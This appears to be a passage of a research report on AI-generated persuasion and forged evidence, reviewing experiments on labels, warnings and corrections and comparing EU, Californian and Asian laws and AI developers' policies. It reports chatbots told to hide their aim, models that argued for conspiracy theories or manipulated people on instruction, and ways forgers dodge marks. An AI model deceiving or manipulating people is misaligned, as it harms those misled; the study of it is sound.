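Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The effect with the AI label differed from the effect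 with no label by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it.

This result does not mean readers were careless, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is still sound if a machine wrote it. A photograph's value as evidence, however, depends on how it was made.

An AI label also adds little when people already know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

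Another group saw the same label together with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. Participants also found the conversation more manipulative and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. The disclosure reduced the estimated effect on all 60 issues, even though the researchers had picked issues on which chatbots were already known to persuade well.

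A forger will not publish such instructions, so somebody else would have to discover the forger's purpose and tell viewers about it.

Telling people that a message targets them does not seem to help much either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people real political adverts from Facebook, some of which matched the participant's level of openness to experience, a personality trait. On half of the matching adverts, a pop-up warned that the text's style seemed tailored to the reader. In three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people rated matching adverts 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The pop-ups reduced the ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

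Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took the pop-up as confirmation that an advert suited them. But the adverts contained no forged evidence, and the ratings measure only how persuasive people found the adverts. A warning might work better against a forged document, because a suspiciously good fit with the viewer's beliefs is a reason to doubt that the document is genuine.

### Less trust does not mean less influence

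A warning can lower people's opinion of a source without making it much less influential. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, in which a flattering AI system carried no label or one of three warnings. The more explicit warnings made people rate the system as less objective, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment, in which people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

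The opposite happened in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, where the reminder that deepfakes exist lowered people's ratings of Carter's guilt by 1.4 points but did not make them more likely to call the fake video a deepfake. To learn whether a label protects people, researchers therefore have to measure belief in the claim as well as trust in the message.

### Labels on pictures

Labels reduce belief in fake pictures, but not by much. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI images that had already circulated online. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is five or six points. In the first experiment, a "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations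 and an "AI-Generated" label by 0.14. The "AI-Generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

*It Works When It Works*, a preprint on two experiments with political images, reports that labels changed people's views about how an image was made but not about whether it was true.

An AI label is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people 24 posts, each pairing a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But labels made people less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse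 at telling true claims from false.

A forger could exploit this by putting a false caption on a genuine photograph, such as one of fish that died in a heatwave.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, also reports that labels reduced belief in true claims. In a smaller experiment described by The Debrief, AI labels made false posts about science more credible and accurate ones less credible.

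### What a missing label implies

When some fakes are labeled, people may assume that unlabeled pictures are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real photographs, and labeled three of the AI images for two thirds of the participants. Labels lowered people's ratings of whether the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ratings of unlabeled pictures rose by about 0.02. The increase seemed larger for real photographs than for unlabeled fakes, but the study was too small to confirm this.

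With these figures, if platforms label a share s of all fakes, the average rating of a fake changes by

−0.09 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s).

Labeling therefore reduces belief in fakes overall if platforms catch more than about 18% of them, assuming the effect on unlabeled pictures stays the same size. But a fake that arrives in a private message has no label, so labeling other pictures only increases belief in it.

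A missing label can be some evidence that an item is real. If platforms label a share s of fakes, the absence of a label multiplies the odds of forgery by 1 − s. Platforms probably label very few deliberate forgeries, so a missing label should hardly reassure Owen.

In *It Works When It Works*, seeing labeled images made later unlabeled fakes seem more authentic, but it also made viewers more skeptical in general. The two effects nearly canceled out.

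### The cost to real evidence

General warnings can lead people to distrust genuine recordings. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, had 1,925 Americans watch a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Half saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, and lowered by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

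In their other experiment, 1,396 people saw an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. The warning raised suspicion of the real recording by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale and of a deepfake version by 0.5 points, but it did not help people tell the two apart.

This doubt helps anyone embarrassed by a real recording. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* explains that the liar's dividend arises when people who want to discredit a genuine video dismiss it as a deepfake. Ternovski and colleagues note that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. False accusations can also harm innocent people. Police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of cheerleaders vaping, but forensic experts found no evidence that anyone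 had manipulated the video.

Clark and Lewandowsky's table gives some experimental support for the liar's dividend. Falsely flagging the real recording of Carter as a deepfake lowered his guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, removing more than a third of the recording's effect. In the experiment with the influencer, a false flag made a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The flag appeared to come from a social media platform, and a politician's own denial might be less effective because he has an obvious motive to lie.

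News organizations may lose trust in the same way. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults an article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-made. Among those who believed the image was AI-made, demand for the outlet's newsletter was about 10 percentage points lower and ratings of the outlet were lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real. This may be partly because people who already distrust an outlet are more likely to think its pictures are fake.

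### Corrections under good conditions

A correction can address the claim as well as the forged item. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, corrections lowered average belief in false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of how convincing the picture had been. In the first conspiracy experiment with a lying chatbot, a corrective conversation left belief 5.8 points below its starting level.

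In the bridge example, a correction can do more than cancel the fake. The forged report raised the resident's belief that the bridge was unsound from 30% to 72%, when he thought there was a 10% chance it was forged. Proof of the forgery should return him to 30%. So should a genuine inspection that finds the bridge sound, if he trusts it as much as he had trusted the fake, even if nobody exposes the forgery. If he gets both, he should end at about 7%.

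Both experiments were best cases, with a prompt correction that people could hardly miss and that addressed the exact claim. Outside a study, many people who see a fake never see its correction. If a share r of them do, and the correction removes a share c of the effect, then

share of the effect that remains = 1 − r × c.

A perfect correction that reaches one viewer in five leaves 80% of the total effect in place. For a fake sent to one person, the chance that a correction reaches them may be close to zero, because no fact-checker knows the fake exists. A correction may also come too late, after someone has voted or a family has paid a ransom.

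### Corrections that answer the person

AI can shorten the delay by making corrections faster. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Before the 2024 US election, they assigned each of 4,293 registered voters one of five false election rumors. Some voters first read a short AI-written article that described the rumor and gave accurate information about it, a technique called pre-bunking. Others read about remote work and urban planning. Both groups then read an article aimed at persuading readers of the rumor, adapted from the news site Breitbart.

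Confidence in the rumor rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among those who had read about urban planning, and fell slightly among those who had read the pre-bunking article. Some of the benefit remained a week later. After experts refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked as well as articles that had received further human review.

The researchers tailored each article to a rumor rather than a reader, and that may be enough against some tailored fakes. A forger can generate a different photograph for every angler, but if all the photographs support the claim that incinerators kill fish, one article can prepare people for all of them. Ruth, Owen and Dana each saw evidence for a different claim, so someone trying to pre-bunk the fakes would have to predict all three claims and write three articles.

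A corrector can instead respond to the specific item a person saw. The second chatbot in the conspiracy experiment did this, but no group received an equally good generic correction for comparison. In principle, tailoring should help the corrector most when the forgery is tailored too. If everyone in town saw the nurse's story, one public correction would suit them all, but if only Dana saw it, that correction would do nothing for Owen.

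The corrector has some advantages. In the conspiracy experiments, a requirement to use only accurate arguments weakened the case for a theory far more than the case against it. Being open about the aim of a correction may not make it much less effective, because the dialogues in *Just the Facts* worked nearly as well when people knew the AI's aim in advance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosure reduced the effect much more, but their disclosure included an order to hide the bot's purpose, which an honest corrector would not need.

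A forger can choose whom to approach and when, while a corrector usually has to wait until somebody asks whether an item is real. The better a fake fits a viewer's beliefs, the less likely the viewer is to ask. Software could check every incoming file without being asked, but viewers would have to let it read their private messages.

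## What do laws and AI developers do about it?

Most of the relevant laws cover either fabrication or tailoring, but not both. Rules in the European Union (EU), California, China, India and South Korea require AI companies to mark what their software makes, whoever the audience is. An EU law on political advertising restricts the use of personal data to choose who sees a message, whether or not the message is true. The EU's ban on manipulative AI could in principle cover a forgery tailored to its victim, but only where significant harm is likely. AI developers also set their own rules, which bind only users of their products.

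### Marks and labels under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the images, video, audio and text that their systems generate. People who use these systems must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, and must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies until December 2 to add the marks to the output of systems already on the market.

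In July the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, published non-binding guidelines on how it reads these duties, covering many practical cases. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, to include realistic AI images, audio and video of objects, places and events as well as people. The Commission also counts things that do not exist but plausibly could. Owen's photograph of dead fish would therefore be a deepfake under EU law, although no real person appears in it.

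People who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt from the duty to label, even if they post a deepfake on social media. An organized campaign group would probably have to label Owen's photograph, but a volunteer who made the same picture on her own initiative might not.

The other exception concerns text, which needs a label only if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it. Private messages and posts in small closed chats do not count as published. If the group put the nurse's story on a public website, it would have to label the story as AI-made unless a person had reviewed it, checked its facts and taken editorial responsibility. If the group sent the story only to Dana, it would not have to label it, so tailoring a written fake to one person can take it outside the labeling rule. Deepfakes have no such exception, so Owen's picture needs a label even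 in a private message.

The marking duty covers AI systems that anyone can download for free, but not free components, such as a model on its own. A forger who built an image generator around such a model would probably take on the duty to mark its output, but would have a strong reason to ignore it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. If the campaign group counted as a small business with a turnover of €50,000, it would risk at most €1,500. With a 1% chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most €15. The marking rules put far more pressure on Google or OpenAI than on the people who misuse their tools.

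### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in June 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains its main requirements in *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission and a board of national representatives concluded that no single marking technique is at once effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other systems. The code therefore generally requires two: signed data attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content. Companies that sign must also offer detection tools, generally for free, and make watermark detection work across companies by February 2, 2027.

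Signing does not protect a company from investigation, but companies that don't sign have to prove to the authorities that their own methods are adequate. By November 18, 2026, 266 organizations had signed (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Midjourney, whose image generator made the fakes in several of the experiments on false pictures, had not signed. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, Chinese companies whose models covert influence teams ran on their own computers.

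The deadline for making detection tools compatible could help someone like Owen, who would otherwise have to try each company's tool in turn. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's efforts to build trust across platforms. A shared detector would still miss pictures without a watermark.

Social media platforms that only carry other people's content have no labeling duty under the AI Act, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks on that content. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections. It lists prominent labels on realistic fakes, including those made without AI, as one measure they can take.

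### The ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the penalties since August 2, 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

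An invented nurse is plainly a deceptive technique, but the EU AI Act prohibits such a technique only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and that authorities should consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is. The Commission's guidelines treat lawful persuasion separately and give transparent personalized recommendations as an example. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for prohibition is high and partly subjective.

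Dana's case comes closest to meeting it. If the incinerator plan fails, the landfill will keep catching fire and her son will keep breathing the smoke. But her one vote is unlikely to decide the matter, and an authority would struggle to prove that the nurse's story changed her vote. Experiments measure average shifts, so they cannot show what one voter would otherwise have done. An authority would have a better case if the group had sent such stories to thousands of residents, because even a small average effect could then swing a close vote.

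The ban fits fraud more easily, because the loss is obvious when a deepfaked finance chief tricks an employee into transferring money. But fraud was already a crime, so the ban adds little except a way to pursue the makers of the tools.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban some fakes outright. Since December 2, the Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A developer breaks these rules by designing a system for that purpose, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. The law has no equivalent ban on forged evidence. One reason may be that software can often recognize a nude image, whereas a picture of dead fish could be meant for a film, a school project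 or a deception.

### Limits on political targeting

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is the law that deals most directly with tailoring. It covers messages designed to influence a vote at any level, including a local referendum. Online advertisers may use personal data to target a political message at a person or group only if the people concerned supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, advertisers may not use sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health, to profile people. Fines can reach 6% of an advertiser's annual income, budget or turnover.

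If the incinerator town were in the EU, this law would probably cover all three fakes, because the group chose each one using personal data that nobody had agreed to share for that purpose. Dana's fake also used information about her son's health. But the law restricts targeting whether or not the material is true, so the group would break it by sending Ruth genuine soil readings chosen in the same way, but not by sending one forged report to every household.

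Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU when its political advertising rules took effect, which removed the easiest way to run targeted campaigns. But a person can still pose as a neighbor in a private chat without buying an advert. The law may still apply if the message is part of an organized campaign, but someone has to report it, and the recipient has no reason to report evidence they believe.

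### California and Asia

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU's marking duty. It applies to generators that have more than a million monthly users and are accessible in the state. Their makers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day. Indicator said the seven companies in its test without a dedicated tool appeared to be breaking current rules. The California law does not cover text, so it would not apply to the nurse's story.

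China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require companies that offer AI generators to add a visible label to the content and a hidden one to the file's data. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn users about content they suspect is AI-made. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The rules set no fines of their own, so authorities punish violations under existing laws.

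India amended its internet rules in February 2026. Services that generate realistic audio and images must label them visibly and, where technically feasible, attach a permanent identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare AI content and check their answers. A service that doesn't comply can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. The rules also require services to act against AI-made false documents, so they are unusually relevant to Ruth's lab report.

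South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it, label the output, and give clear notice of realistic fakes. These duties don't apply to people who only use such a service to make a picture. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent marking duty, as Faegre Drinker notes.

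### What AI developers commit to

AI developers can act earlier than any regulator, because a forger who uses their models has to ask for the forgery. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and they often name abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Companies disagree about whether persuasion should be one of those abilities.

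Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in ways that could cause severe harm. In March 2026 the company published experiments in which about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The model could change people's beliefs and behavior when instructed to manipulate them, but the number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict its success, so developers cannot measure the danger just by counting tactics in transcripts.

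OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests models for catastrophic risks, included persuasion as one of four risk categories. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it removed the category and said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

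OpenAI had reasonable grounds for its decision. Its own investigations keep finding influence operations with few real readers, and nobody has shown that persuasion by a chatbot can cause harm on that scale. But investigations start only after someone has misused a model. Routine persuasion tests before release can reveal that a new version is more persuasive, as the later GPT-4o was, and without them a company could release such a change unknowingly.

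Anthropic also set no threshold for persuasion in the 2025 versions of its framework, reasoning that researchers did not understand the capability well enough. The company relies more on its rules for users. A revision that took effect in September 2025 allowed more ordinary political work but prohibited uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters. The revised rules are among the few laws or company policies that address both fabrication and tailoring.

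Developers' rules for users only matter if models or staff enforce them. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually would not argue for a conspiracy theory when told to, while models from Anthropic and two other developers usually did. Developers' policies are therefore a poor guide to what their models will do when someone asks for a convincing lie.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

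The 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, which draws on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, is cautious about all of these measures and makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI can change people's beliefs in experiments at least as well as untrained people can, but they find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world or that it works better than manipulation by humans. In one source they cite, only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-made.

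The report describes the evidence on tailoring as mixed. Some studies found gains of about three percentage points, while others found small gains or none. This agrees with the larger experiments on demographic tailoring, though the report does not separate tailoring to a person's traits from tailoring to their reasons.

Labeling AI-generated content has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. There is also little evidence that education about AI helps, and people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived. Training models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. Strict limits on AI persuasion could also block useful work, because tutors and health advisers have to persuade people too.

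The February 2026 report lists several research gaps, including whether AI can instill false beliefs as easily as true ones. Since then, the experiments on conspiracy theories and on confident quiz-takers have answered part of that question for written conversations. Other gaps remain, including how manipulation works, how long its effects last under realistic conditions, and what role social media platforms play in spreading it. Ethical limits make realistic experiments difficult. The report does not separately examine evidence forged to fit a particular person, so governments have no official estimate of how much tailoring adds to a forgery's effect.

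### Would any of this have stopped the three fakes?

Suppose the incinerator town is in the EU, and the group made all three fakes with a commercial AI system and sent each one privately. The table shows which of the main rules would apply. For the California row, suppose also that the system's developer is subject to that state's law.

| Rule | Ruth's lab report | Owen's photograph | Dana's testimonial |
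|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty on AI companies to mark output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duty on users to label | Only if it is an image of a page | Yes | No |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Probably not | Probably not | Arguably |
| EU limits on political targeting | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| California's marking duty | Only if it is an image of a page | Yes | No |

Even where a rule applies, it may not stop the fake. The group probably wouldn't label its own forgery, and only the recipient would see that the label was missing. Owen's photograph would carry the developer's signed record and watermark, but a screenshot would remove the record, and the watermark would help only if he ran the picture through a detector that recognized it. If he did, he would be the only one of the three residents with a good chance of discovering the fraud.

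Marks on text are much weaker, so Ruth and Dana could not count on them. The group could also type Ruth's dioxin figures into an ordinary word processor, and then no AI law would apply. If the report used a real laboratory's name, the laboratory might be able to sue or report it to the police under older forgery and trademark laws, once it found out.

A model could stop a fake before anyone saw it by refusing to write it, but a single request for a nurse's story about asthma looks much like a request for fiction. A tailored campaign is harder to disguise. To send each of 5,000 residents their own forgery, the group would have to give the model thousands of profiles, each with a name, a worry and a request for matching evidence. A developer that monitors its service could notice that pattern, but not if the group ran a downloadable model on its own computer.
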